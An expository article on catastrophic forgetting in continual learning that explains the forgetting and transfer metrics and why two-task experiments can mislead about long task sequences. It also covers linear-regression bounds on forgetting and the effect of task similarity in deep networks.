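# Catastrophic forgetting in short and long task sequences, and what two-task experiments miss

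## Continual learning, forgetting and the two-task experiment

Continual learning means learning from a stream of tasks or data that changes over time, without retraining from scratch on everything. A task is a dataset or environment on which a model trains for a period before moving to the next. For example, a model might learn to sort photographs of cats and dogs, then photographs of cars and lorries. Artificial neural networks are poor at continual learning because training on a new task tends to reduce performance on earlier ones. When the drop is large, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

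A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually uses the same weights for every task. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and so most likely away from values that suited the old ones. The same network can learn both tasks when it is trained on a mix of examples from each, so forgetting need not mean that the network lacks capacity. Companies often avoid forgetting by periodically retraining the whole network on all their data, which is very expensive.

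Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains in today's large models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language models are trained in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. It argues that scale and broad initial training reduce interference but do not eliminate it.

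Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from two-task experiments, in which a network trains on task A, then on task B, and the experimenter measures how much of A it retains or how much A helped with B. Systems that keep learning in use would meet far more tasks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato observed that most work on task sequences used only a small number of tasks, and used 20 themselves. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports image classification over sequences of 100 to 301 tasks. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, most studies had also tested only a small number of tasks in sequence when *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act together, included a run of 100 tasks. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first run of that length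 in the field. Performance declined gradually as the tasks accumulated.

### Measuring what a network keeps

Suppose a model learns T tasks in order. After each one, the experimenter tests it on all T tasks, using examples it never trained on, and records the results in a table, where R(t,i) is the accuracy on task i after learning task t. An invented example has three tasks, each a choice between two answers, so guessing scores 50%.

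| Accuracy, in % | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After learning task 1 | 96 | 54 | 52 |
| After learning task 2 | 80 | 94 | 58 |
| After learning task 3 | 60 | 84 | 93 |
| A fresh network trained on this task alone | 96 | 92 | 96 |
| One network trained on all three tasks mixed | 96 | 94 | 95 |

Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of the sequence:

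[R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T = (60 + 84 + 93) / 3 = 79.

The network that trained on the mixture averages 95. But an average doesn't show how scores differ between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second, which has the same average as a completely rigid model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Backward transfer measures how later training changes performance on earlier tasks. It is the accuracy at the end minus the accuracy just after learning each task, averaged over every task except the last: [(60 − 96) + (84 − 94)] / 2 = −23. A positive value would mean that later tasks had improved performance on earlier ones.

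Forgetting is usually defined as backward transfer with the sign reversed, here 23 points. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead subtract the current accuracy from the best earlier accuracy. The two measures differ when later training first improves accuracy on a task and then reduces it. In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 70, 80, 60 and 50% over four tasks. Forgetting is 30 points when measured from the 80% peak, but only 20 when measured by backward transfer, which starts from the initial 70%.

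The task 1 column in the invented table also shows two quantities that are often both called "forgetting". Early forgetting, the loss right after the second task, is 96 − 80 = 16 points, and it is the only one a two-task experiment can measure. Long-run forgetting, the loss after further tasks, reaches 36 points by the end of the sequence.

Researchers define forward transfer in different ways. One definition is how much earlier training helps or hinders learning a later task, compared with learning it from scratch. By that definition, the network gained 2 points on task 2 (94 against 92) and lost 3 on task 3 (93 against 96), a mean of −0.5. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also compares with training from scratch, but defines positive forward transfer as faster learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead take the network's accuracy on a task just before it starts training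 on that task and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network, which gives [(54 − 50) + (58 − 50)] / 2 = +6. The same network therefore shows slight harm or a modest benefit, depending on the definition. For a system that must keep learning, the comparison with training from scratch is more useful, because a head start on a task helps little if the network then learns the task less well.

Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the shortfall on the newest task relative to a network trained on all the data so far. For task 3, it is 95 − 93 = 2 points. Intransigence rises when a method protects old tasks too strictly. A network's ability to learn new tasks, called its plasticity, can also decline over a long sequence even when nothing protects the old tasks.

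All these figures come from testing the network without retraining it, which may overstate the loss. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an older alternative, the savings measure, which retrains the network on the old material and times how long it takes to recover. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned very quickly, although later work found cases where they did not. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea by testing image classifiers after they see a few examples of a task. We therefore cannot tell from a score of 60 on task 1 whether the network has lost the knowledge or could recover it after seeing a few examples.

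### Reference points and protective methods

Naive sequential training, which trains on each task in turn and does nothing to prevent forgetting, is the usual lower reference point. Joint training on the data from all tasks is the usual upper one. Training from scratch on a single task is the baseline for forward transfer. Continual learning methods aim to approach the performance of joint training without keeping all the data and retraining on it each time. Van de Ven and colleagues count six computational approaches, but three broader categories cover most of the methods that matter for long sequences.

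Regularization methods penalize changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how much the weight matters to A, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that solve B, some of them close to the solution for A.

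Replay approximates joint training with less computation by mixing stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. Parameter isolation reserves separate weights or modules for each task, which prevents interference as long as unused modules remain and the system can identify which one to use. Each approach becomes harder to maintain as tasks accumulate: penalties build up or become outdated, a fixed store of examples has to cover more tasks, and reserved modules fill the network or make it grow.

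### Whether the model knows which task it faces

The same sequence of tasks can be easy or very hard, depending on what the model has to work out at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings that differ in this respect and illustrates them with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In all three, the model trains on the same five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

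| Setting | What the model must answer | Naive sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of the two digits is it, given the task? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the first or second digit of its pair, with the task unknown? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of all ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

The last figure for naive training is what one would expect from a network that recognizes only the two most recent digits. EWC scored 98.6% in the task-incremental setting and 64.0% in the domain-incremental one, and failed completely in the class-incremental one. A report that a method "prevents forgetting" on split MNIST therefore means little unless the reader knows the setting. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, also object to the task-incremental setting, the easiest of the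 three, because someone who always knew the task could keep a separate model for each.

### From word lists to neural networks

The two-task design is older than the networks it is now used to test. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. People gradually forgot the first list as they learned the second.

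Three decades later, McCloskey and Cohen gave neural networks a comparable test. Their network first learned the 17 sums of single digits that include a one, and then the 17 that include a two. According to French, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. A second experiment followed Barnes and Underwood's lists more closely and produced the same abrupt forgetting. Some loss was expected, but Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small changes to the weights might largely cancel out in their effect on old knowledge. The phenomenon was called "catastrophic" because of its contrast with gradual human forgetting.

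McCloskey and Cohen asked whether such networks could serve as models of human memory, and one change of training material was enough to raise that question. Engineers later adopted the same design. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained deep networks on an "old task" and then a "new task", using three kinds of task pair. One pair used the same digits with their pixels shuffled differently, another used product reviews from two categories, and the last combined reviews with digits. Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each example, gave the best results for all three pairs. The ranking of activation functions, the formulas by which units turn input into output, changed from pair to pair, so some conclusions depended on which two tasks were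 chosen.

The two-task design is appealing because only training on B comes between the two measurements of A, so B must account for the change. With a third task, C, a further loss on A may come from C itself, or from B having already moved the weights to a place where C does more harm. Two tasks are also far easier to treat mathematically, because they have only two possible orders and one pair whose similarity matters, while ten tasks have more than 3.6 million orders and 45 pairs.

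A two-task experiment also takes little compute, so researchers can test many configurations and datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues tried 25 random configurations for each of eight combinations of training method and activation function on each of three task pairs, or 600 networks in all. Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, built twelve task pairs from each of nine image datasets. They kept to two tasks because deep networks already show pronounced forgetting with two. That is a good reason if the aim is to expose a weakness, since there is little reason to trust a method over a hundred tasks if it forgets the first while learning the second. But success on two tasks is much weaker evidence that a method will retain what it learns over a long sequence. Farquhar and Gal make this point explicitly, and list "more than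 two tasks" among five requirements for a sound evaluation.

### Three extrapolations

A reader who carries a two-task result over to a long sequence may be assuming any of three things, and they can fail separately.

One is that the amount of forgetting carries over to longer sequences. In the invented table, task 1 lost 16 points when the network learned task 2. If every further task removed another 16, accuracy would fall to the level of guessing after about three. If each loss were half the one before, the total would never exceed 32 points. The two-task measurement fits both cases. It can also miss the problem altogether. Pfülb and Gepperth found no catastrophic forgetting in any model or dataset when the two tasks differed only in a shuffling of the pixels, and they warned that the outcome with more tasks was unknown. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did see forgetting on shuffled digits,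 and it compounded as they added tasks. But their plain network had already lost accuracy at the first change of task, so details of training must account for part of the difference between the two studies.

The rate of forgetting per task also depends in part on how the experimenter divides training into tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trained a small network to imitate another whose weights drifted smoothly along a set path. They divided the same path into more or fewer tasks, keeping total computation constant. Using more tasks raised the final error on parts of the path unlike its end and lowered it on parts that resembled the end, even some that came much earlier.

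Another assumption, that whichever method best protects A against B will also do best over many tasks, does not always hold. Goodfellow's early experiments on pairs of tasks led to a clear recommendation of dropout. But when Kirkpatrick and colleagues extended the sequence of shuffled-digit tasks, dropout alone fell behind EWC, whose error grew only modestly. EWC was their own method, but Farquhar and Gal found a similar pattern when they tested other groups' methods as well as their own. They compared a regularization method, supplemented with 40 stored examples per task, with a replay method that generates its own examples. The two methods performed equally well after two tasks of class-incremental split MNIST, but the replay method was clearly better over all five.

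Experimenters often use pairs of tasks to learn whether a factor, such as the similarity of the tasks, increases or reduces forgetting. The last assumption is that the effect has the same direction in a longer sequence. Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested a related expectation on whole sequences. They estimated how difficult each task was and how much neighbouring tasks differed, then correlated both with the final error. Sequences of harder tasks ended with more errors. Larger differences between neighbours had little or no correlation with the final error, and in some cases the correlation was negative once the difficulty of the tasks was held equal. This result does not settle how similarity affects forgetting, because final error also reflects failure to learn, and a sum over neighbours ignores every other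 pair in the sequence. Korte and colleagues cite work by Ramasesh and others in which the earlier tasks determined whether high similarity led to more forgetting or less. A two-task experiment that starts with a fresh network cannot test the effect of a longer history, because only one task comes before the second.

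## How small losses add up in a linear model

In linear regression, one can calculate exactly how a long sequence of tasks affects performance on the first. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) did this in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* for two tasks, for many tasks seen once, and for tasks that repeat. In their model, training on a second task can leave performance on the first almost unchanged, even when training on a hundred tasks of the same kind destroys it almost completely.

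### Why learning a task is a projection

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Evron and colleagues assume that the model has more weights than any task has independent examples, which means many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. They also assume that one setting, w*, fits all the tasks at once. They use naive sequential training, starting each task with the weights from the previous task and continuing until the error on the new task is zero.

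Let the rows of a matrix X be a task's inputs, and let w* be weights that produce the correct outputs, y = Xw*. Gradient descent adjusts the weights w to reduce the squared error ‖Xw − y‖², whose gradient is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y). This gradient is a combination of the rows of X, so each training step moves the weights only in directions spanned by the task's inputs.

Now let e = w − w* be the remaining error in the weights. When training ends, Xe = 0, so e has no component left in the directions of the task's data. Its component in all other directions is the same as before. Geometrically, training drops a perpendicular from the old weights onto the task's solution space, the set of all weight settings that fit the task. If P_t is the projection for the t-th task, then

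e_t = P_t e_{t−1} = P_t ⋯ P_2 P_1 e_0.

A perpendicular projection never lengthens a vector, so no task moves the weights further from w*. By Pythagoras' theorem, each task reduces the squared length of e by the squared distance from the old weights to the new solution space.

The loss on an earlier task depends on a different distance, from the current weights to that task's own solution space. Evron and colleagues scale the data so that the loss is at most the square of this distance, and reaches that limit in the worst case. They also limit w* to a length of 1 and start training from zero weights, so no loss can exceed 1. Forgetting arises in the model because the weights can move away from an old task's solution space even as they move closer to w*.

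### Two tasks

Suppose that the solution spaces of two tasks meet at an angle θ. After task 1, the error e lies within the first solution space and has a length of at most 1. Learning task 2 turns it by θ and shortens it by a factor of cos θ, which leaves the weights at most cos θ · sin θ away from the first solution space. The loss on task 1 is the square of that distance, and the loss on task 2 is zero. The average forgetting over the two tasks is therefore at most

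½ cos²θ · sin²θ = ⅛ sin²(2θ).

Forgetting after the second task never exceeds 1/8, which it reaches when the two solution spaces meet at 45 degrees. With more than two weights, the spaces can meet at several angles, and the angle that causes the most forgetting sets the limit. Evron and colleagues prove that the second task causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when each angle is either 0 or 90 degrees. Two tasks at 0 degrees impose the same requirement on the weights, and two tasks at 90 degrees depend on separate directions in the weights.

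In a two-task experiment on this model, the loss cannot exceed 0.25 on the first task or 0.125 on average over both tasks. The worst possible loss on this scale is 1.

### Many tasks, each seen once

Longer sequences have no such limit. In one case, the model has two weights and each task has one example, so every solution space is a line in the plane. All the lines cross at w*, and each is rotated by an angle δ from the one before. The true solution has length 1 and lies along the first line. This is the worst case, because the starting weights already fit task 1 and learning it removes none of the error.

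After t tasks, e lies along the t-th line and has a length of cos^(t−1)(δ). The angle between that line and the first is (t−1)δ, so the loss on task 1 is

cos^(2(t−1))(δ) · sin²((t−1)δ).

The table applies this formula to sequences that all end at a right angle to the first task and differ only in their number of steps.

| Turn between tasks | Number of tasks | Loss on task 1 after two tasks | Loss on task 1 at the end |
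|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30° | 4 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 9° | 11 | 0.024 | 0.78 |
| 1° | 91 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |

For turns of 45 degrees or less, the sequences with the least early forgetting have the most long-run forgetting. At 1 degree, the final loss is about 3,200 times the loss after two tasks.

Small steps in the same direction add to the weights' distance from the first line, and the loss on task 1 is the square of that distance. Ten such steps take the weights about ten times as far and cause about 100 times the loss. After 11 tasks at 1 degree, the loss on task 1 is 0.030, or 99 times the loss after two. At the start of such a sequence, the damage per task grows. The third task adds about three times as much loss as the second, and the fourth about five times as much. Simple extrapolation from the two-task result would miss this growth. If each of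 the 90 later tasks added the same 0.0003, the final loss would be 0.027.

The top row of the table has the same first and last tasks as the bottom row but shows no forgetting. A model that goes straight from one line to its perpendicular lands on w*, where the two lines cross, and so fits every task. The intermediate tasks cause the forgetting, because each one turns the error a little and removes almost none of it. After 91 tasks spaced 1 degree apart, the weights are still 0.986 away from w*, compared with 1 at the start. Joint training on any two of those tasks would find w* and solve all 91. Evron and colleagues point to the related quantum Zeno effect in physics, in which closely spaced measurements steer the state of a quantum system.

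These figures are for the first task only. Averaged over all 91 tasks, forgetting at the end of the 1-degree sequence is 0.49, because the model still fits recent tasks well. To push the average towards 1, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first line and use the rest to turn to the perpendicular. Consecutive tasks remain similar, so the error hardly shrinks, and the last task is almost at a right angle to most of the earlier ones. Their method reaches an average above 0.9 with 7,201 tasks, 7,081 of them in the first 7.4 degrees and 120 in the rest of the quarter turn. The gap between worst-case average forgetting and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k for a sequence of k tasks, so there is no general guarantee against forgetting when tasks arrive once each in an arbitrary order.

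*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be* calls the sequence adversarial, and this depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose we shuffle the 91 tasks of the 1-degree example, and the starting error again lies along the first line. Neighbouring lines now differ by about 30 degrees on average, and the expected loss on the first task after two tasks rises from 0.0003 to about 0.13. But each projection now removes a large part of the error, and by the end of the sequence the expected loss on any task is below one millionth. Someone who stopped after two tasks would prefer the original order, even though it leaves a higher loss at the end of the sequence.

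Patterns other than gradual rotation can also be harmful. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs a task sequence in d dimensions with average forgetting of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), a lower bound that approaches 1/8 as d grows.

### When tasks return

The outcome changes if old tasks keep coming back, because the model can't keep having a large loss on them each time they return. By Pythagoras' theorem, when a task arrives, the squared length of e falls by at least the model's current loss on that task. The squared length starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so the losses on tasks as they arrive can't add up to more than 1 over the whole sequence. In the 1-degree example they add up to only 0.027, which is why so much of the error survives.

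The simplest case is a pair of tasks that alternate. After k rounds of training, half of them on each task, average forgetting is at most

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) · sin²θ.

For k = 2 this is the earlier formula, with its maximum at 45 degrees. As k grows, the worst angle shrinks to about 13 degrees after ten passes through the pair and about 4 degrees after a hundred. Two tasks at 45 degrees have a worst-case average forgetting of 0.125 after one pass and less than a millionth after ten. At 5 degrees, it is only 0.0038 after one pass but still 0.0033 after ten.

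The effect of similarity thus depends on how often the tasks are repeated. Forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles after one pass, as some experiments with deep networks also find, and at small angles after many passes. Forgetting between very similar tasks shrinks slowly with repetition because each projection removes little of the error. Even at the worst angle, it falls to about 0.18/(k − 1), so the alternating pair never produces the near-total loss of the rotating sequence.

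Evron and colleagues then consider three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, such as the hours of a day or the seasons of a year. For T tasks, and once the model has gone through the cycle more than T times, they prove that worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training lies between about T²/(65k) and the smaller of

T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k),

where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent examples in any task. Forgetting therefore vanishes in the end, but the guarantee can be very weak. With ten tasks, the first of these upper bounds doesn't fall to 0.1 until the model has trained for a million rounds. Kong, Swartworth and others later obtained a bound of order T³/k, which for ten tasks reaches 0.1 after about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

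A random order gives a better guarantee. If each round uses a task picked at random from the collection, expected forgetting after k rounds is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average number of independent examples per task. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Evron and colleagues also simulated 128 tasks in the plane, chosen to be especially bad for a cyclic order, and the random order produced less forgetting. Later neural network experiments with returning tasks also suggest that a random order reduces forgetting.

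### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

The bound for random orders depends on d, the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights might need billions of rounds before the bound is useful. Between April 2025 and October 2026, researchers removed this dependence and then brought the bound down to the best possible rate.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, on a modified loss. This let them apply the theory of SGD to forgetting and obtain a bound of order 1/k^(1/4) that holds for any number of weights. They also proved the first bound for random orders in which no task appears twice. Forgetting still tends to zero as the sequence grows, so a random order can prevent catastrophic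 forgetting without any repetition. This result generalizes what happened to the 91 shuffled tasks.

The remaining problem was to bound the loss of the final weights. The limit on the sum of arrival losses already gives a bound of order 1/k for the weights at a randomly chosen moment in training, but a system in use has only its latest weights. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the bound for the final weights to 1/√k. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reached 1/k^(3/4) in April. Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reached 1/k. The algorithm in that title is Stefan Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving linear equations, which uses the same projections as sequential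 learning in the linear model.

| Source | Bound for random orders, without constants | Rounds until it falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, April 2025 | 1/k^(1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| Attia and colleagues, July 2025 | 1/k^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | 1/k^(3/4) | about 460 |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | 1/k | 100 |

AI models produced the proof of the last result. Gemini Deep Think suggested a connection to a branch of functional analysis, but its argument was incomplete and cited a theorem that doesn't exist. Dereziński and Dong gave the idea to ChatGPT Pro, which found an elementary proof. The proof compares a random run of k + 1 tasks with the k + 1 shorter runs obtained by leaving out one task at a time. Because each task is an independent random draw, every shorter run is statistically the same as an ordinary run of k tasks. The differences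 between the shorter runs and the full one add up to at most 3, whatever the tasks are, so they average at most 3/(k + 1). This average limits how much squared error one more random task can be expected to remove and therefore, by Pythagoras' theorem, the expected loss on that task.

In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (October 2026), Schliserman and Koren gave a proof that they consider simpler and stated the result for forgetting directly. With data and w* scaled as before, expected forgetting is at most 10/k. Their loss is half the squared error, so the bound is 20/k on the 2022 paper's scale, or 0.02 after 1,000 rounds. Their method also covers some classification problems, where the bound has a larger constant and an extra factor that grows slowly with k.

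Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, penalize any movement away from the previous weights by adding (λ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖² to the loss on each task. Unlike EWC, this treats all weights as equally important. A constant λ gives a bound of order (log k)/k, but choosing its value requires knowing the length of the whole sequence in advance. Increasing λ from task to task improves the bound to order 1/k. Taking fewer training steps on each successive task has a similar effect to raising the penalty.

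Levinstein and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate than 1/k for the loss over all tasks under random draws, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. When they published, the best known bound for training without a penalty was 1/k^(1/4), so adding one seemed to offer a large advantage. The 2026 proofs show that training without a penalty also achieves 1/k. The theory therefore no longer gives a reason to expect an increasing penalty to improve the worst-case rate, although a penalty could still help with particular sequences.

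These improvements apply only when the tasks come in random order, as in many benchmarks that divide a dataset at random. The result for arbitrary orders still holds. A system that learns from gradually changing data may face a sequence closer to the rotating lines, and the bounds for random orders do not apply there.

### What the assumptions leave out

The most restrictive assumption is that one setting of the weights solves every task. Suppose instead that one task assigns the label +1 to an input and another assigns −1 to the same input. Training to convergence on either task then leaves a squared error of 4 on the other. No order or amount of repetition can reduce this error, because the projections have no common solution to approach. Evron and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that forgetting the old task may even be desirable in such cases.

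Real data also contain noise, which a model learns if it fits the examples perfectly. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, allow both noise and a different true solution for each task. In their linear model, one part of forgetting depends on the size of the true solutions, another depends on the differences between them, and a third comes from noise. They assume that the inputs of every task come from the same random distribution, which gives them exact formulas but excludes the geometry of the rotating example, where each task has data in its own direction. The assumption also helps to explain why forgetting in their model disappears as the number of weights tends to infinity, since a limited number of random inputs in a very large space are almost perpendicular to one another.

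*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) studies forgetting without assuming a linear model or training to convergence. Its learner sees each example once, the tasks are noisy and have different best solutions, and the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. The paper derives an upper bound on forgetting, so actual forgetting may be lower. As the data per task increase, the part of the bound that comes from differences between tasks levels off, for the most favourable class of convex losses, at twice the average squared distance between the best solution for the last task and those for the earlier ones. The bound can't reproduce the finding that intermediate similarity is sometimes the most harmful.

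The linear model also leaves out how a deep network learns features, the internal representations it builds from its inputs. In linear regression, the inputs are fixed, and so is the angle between any two tasks, but a deep network changes its features as it trains, so an earlier task can alter how much two later tasks interfere with each other. Evron and colleagues point out that extremely wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, and the results carry over to that case. Schliserman and others have since extended part of the theory to a class of deep networks. In ordinary networks, however, the angles that determine interference in the linear model depend on training, so nobody can calculate them from the tasks in advance.

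## Deep networks with equal early forgetting and different long-run forgetting

Researchers have had to measure how strongly tasks interfere in ordinary deep networks, and most have done so with pairs of tasks. By 2022, several groups had concluded that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. A theory of very wide networks has since shown that similarity affects forgetting differently over long sequences. Two collections of tasks can produce the same loss after the second task and very different losses after the thirtieth.

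### Similarity in two-task experiments

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) trained a network to tell ships from trucks in small photographs, then trained it on a second pair of classes. The network forgot less when the second pair was planes and cars than when it was cats and horses, so similarity seemed to reduce forgetting. But when the first task had four classes (deer, dogs, ships and trucks), later training on planes and cars reduced performance more on ships and trucks than on deer and dogs. Their explanation is that a network that learns animals and vehicles together comes to represent them differently, so later training on vehicles does little damage to its performance on animals. The reversal was weak when they repeated the test on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. After training on new animals, performance fell by 17.5 points on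 the old animals and 15.3 on man-made objects, a difference smaller than the uncertainty.

They also derived a limit on how far one training step on task B can change the network's output for an old image. The limit is the product of the learning rate, the overlap between the old image's features and those of B's images, and the strength of the error signal from B. Unrelated tasks have little overlap, and nearly identical tasks leave few errors to correct, so the product can be large only for moderately similar tasks. To test this, they blended images and labels from task A into task B in varying proportions. Accuracy on A was lowest when A made up about 10–20% of the blend. But blending also replays A, so rehearsal may explain part of the recovery at higher proportions.

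*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) found the same peak in a model simple enough to solve. A "teacher", a small network with fixed weights, labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. Each task has a different teacher, so the experimenter can set the similarity of two tasks exactly by choosing the angle between their teachers' weights. The student had enough units to learn both teachers perfectly, but it still forgot the first, and it forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar.

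In a larger version of the model, the degree of task similarity that caused the most forgetting depended on when Lee and colleagues measured it. Two tasks that were very similar but not identical caused a lot of forgetting soon after the switch, but further training on the second task largely corrected it. They call forgetting at the end of training "long-time" forgetting, by which they mean after more training on the second task, not after more tasks.

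*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traces the peak to individual hidden units, the units between a network's input and its output. The student has two hidden units. One specializes in the first task, and the other stays almost idle. If the second task is nearly the same, the student reuses the specialized unit and barely changes it. If the second task is unrelated, training recruits the idle unit. At intermediate similarity, the student does some of both, which makes the specialized unit worse at the first task.

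All these experiments stopped after two tasks, and newer evidence doesn't always show a peak. Cao and colleagues placed four other tasks between the first task and a final one, and varied how many of the final task's classes were absent from the first. Forgetting of the first task increased as more of those classes were absent. In reinforcement learning, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself, and suggests that the effect of similarity depends on how complex the tasks are.

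### Relevant features and rules

A single similarity score can't distinguish tasks that rely on different information from tasks that use the same information differently. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) therefore use two measures. They study networks so wide that training hardly changes the hidden layers. Each image's features stay almost fixed, so one can calculate from the data how two tasks relate before training on either. In the simplified version of the theory, training changes only the readout, the final layer that turns features into an answer. Training then amounts to the linear model's projection, applied to features instead of raw inputs.

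Relevant-feature similarity, R, is high when the features that determine the answer in one task also appear in the other task's data. Rule similarity, S, is high when those shared features also lead to the same answers in both tasks. Shan and colleagues illustrate the difference with tasks in which a subject smells a mixture of odours and must respond "left" or "right". Two tasks may depend on the same odour but require opposite responses, so R is high and S is low.

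After the network has learned task 2, its error on task 1 is the difference between the two rules, restricted to the features that the tasks share. Squaring this difference gives one squared term for each rule and a cross term. If the relation between the tasks is symmetric, each squared term equals R and the cross term equals −2S, so

early forgetting = R + R − 2S = 2(R − S).

Here forgetting is the squared error on task 1's training data, scaled so that a network that outputs zero for every image scores 1. Suppose two tasks use the same images, with labels of +1 or −1. All the relevant features are shared, so R is 1. If the labels agree, S is also 1 and the network forgets nothing. If the labels differ on half the images, S is 0 and the formula gives 2, which is correct because the network now has a squared error of 4 on half the images and 0 on the rest.

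The formula may also explain why intermediate similarity looked so harmful. R and S are both high for identical tasks and both low for unrelated ones, so R − S is small in either case. R − S is large for tasks that share relevant features but follow different rules, and a single similarity score would place many of these tasks in the middle of the scale.

To vary the measures separately, Shan and colleagues built tasks of 2,000 photographs each, in which 10% of the images were targets labelled +1 or −1 and the rest were distractors labelled 0. They changed how many targets and distractors the tasks shared and how often a shared target switched label. The formula predicted early forgetting accurately throughout. The overall overlap between the tasks' images did not affect early forgetting, so a similarity score based on the images alone would have been little help in predicting it.

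### The same start and a different end

For longer sequences, Shan and colleagues gave every pair of tasks in a sequence the same relation. The loss on the first task after t tasks then closely followed the curve

F(t) = F_max · (1 − e^(−(t−1)/τ)).

F_max is the level the loss approaches, and τ is the number of further tasks it takes to get 63% of the way there. The curve closely fits losses calculated from the theory, but it was not derived mathematically.

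A two-task experiment measures only one point on this curve. The table shows two invented sequences that both have a loss of 0.03 after the second task.

| Tasks learned | Loss on task 1 if τ = 1 | Loss on task 1 if τ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.24 |
| 31 | 0.047 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 0.047 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0.047 | 0.92 |

In the first sequence, the loss has almost stopped growing after five tasks. In the second, it ends up about 19 times as high, close to the loss of a network that outputs zero for every input.

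Adding a third task would distinguish these two sequences, but not every pair. With τ = 15 and the same loss of 0.03 after two tasks, the loss after three would be 0.058, compared with 0.059 for τ = 30, even though the long-run losses would be 0.47 and 0.92. To tell such a pair apart, an experimenter would need either very precise measurements or a sequence long enough for the curve to bend.

Similar tasks behave like the first sequence and dissimilar tasks like the second. Shan and colleagues found that τ depends mainly on relevant-feature similarity. Among sequences with early forgetting below 0.05, τ fell steeply as this similarity rose from zero, then more slowly.

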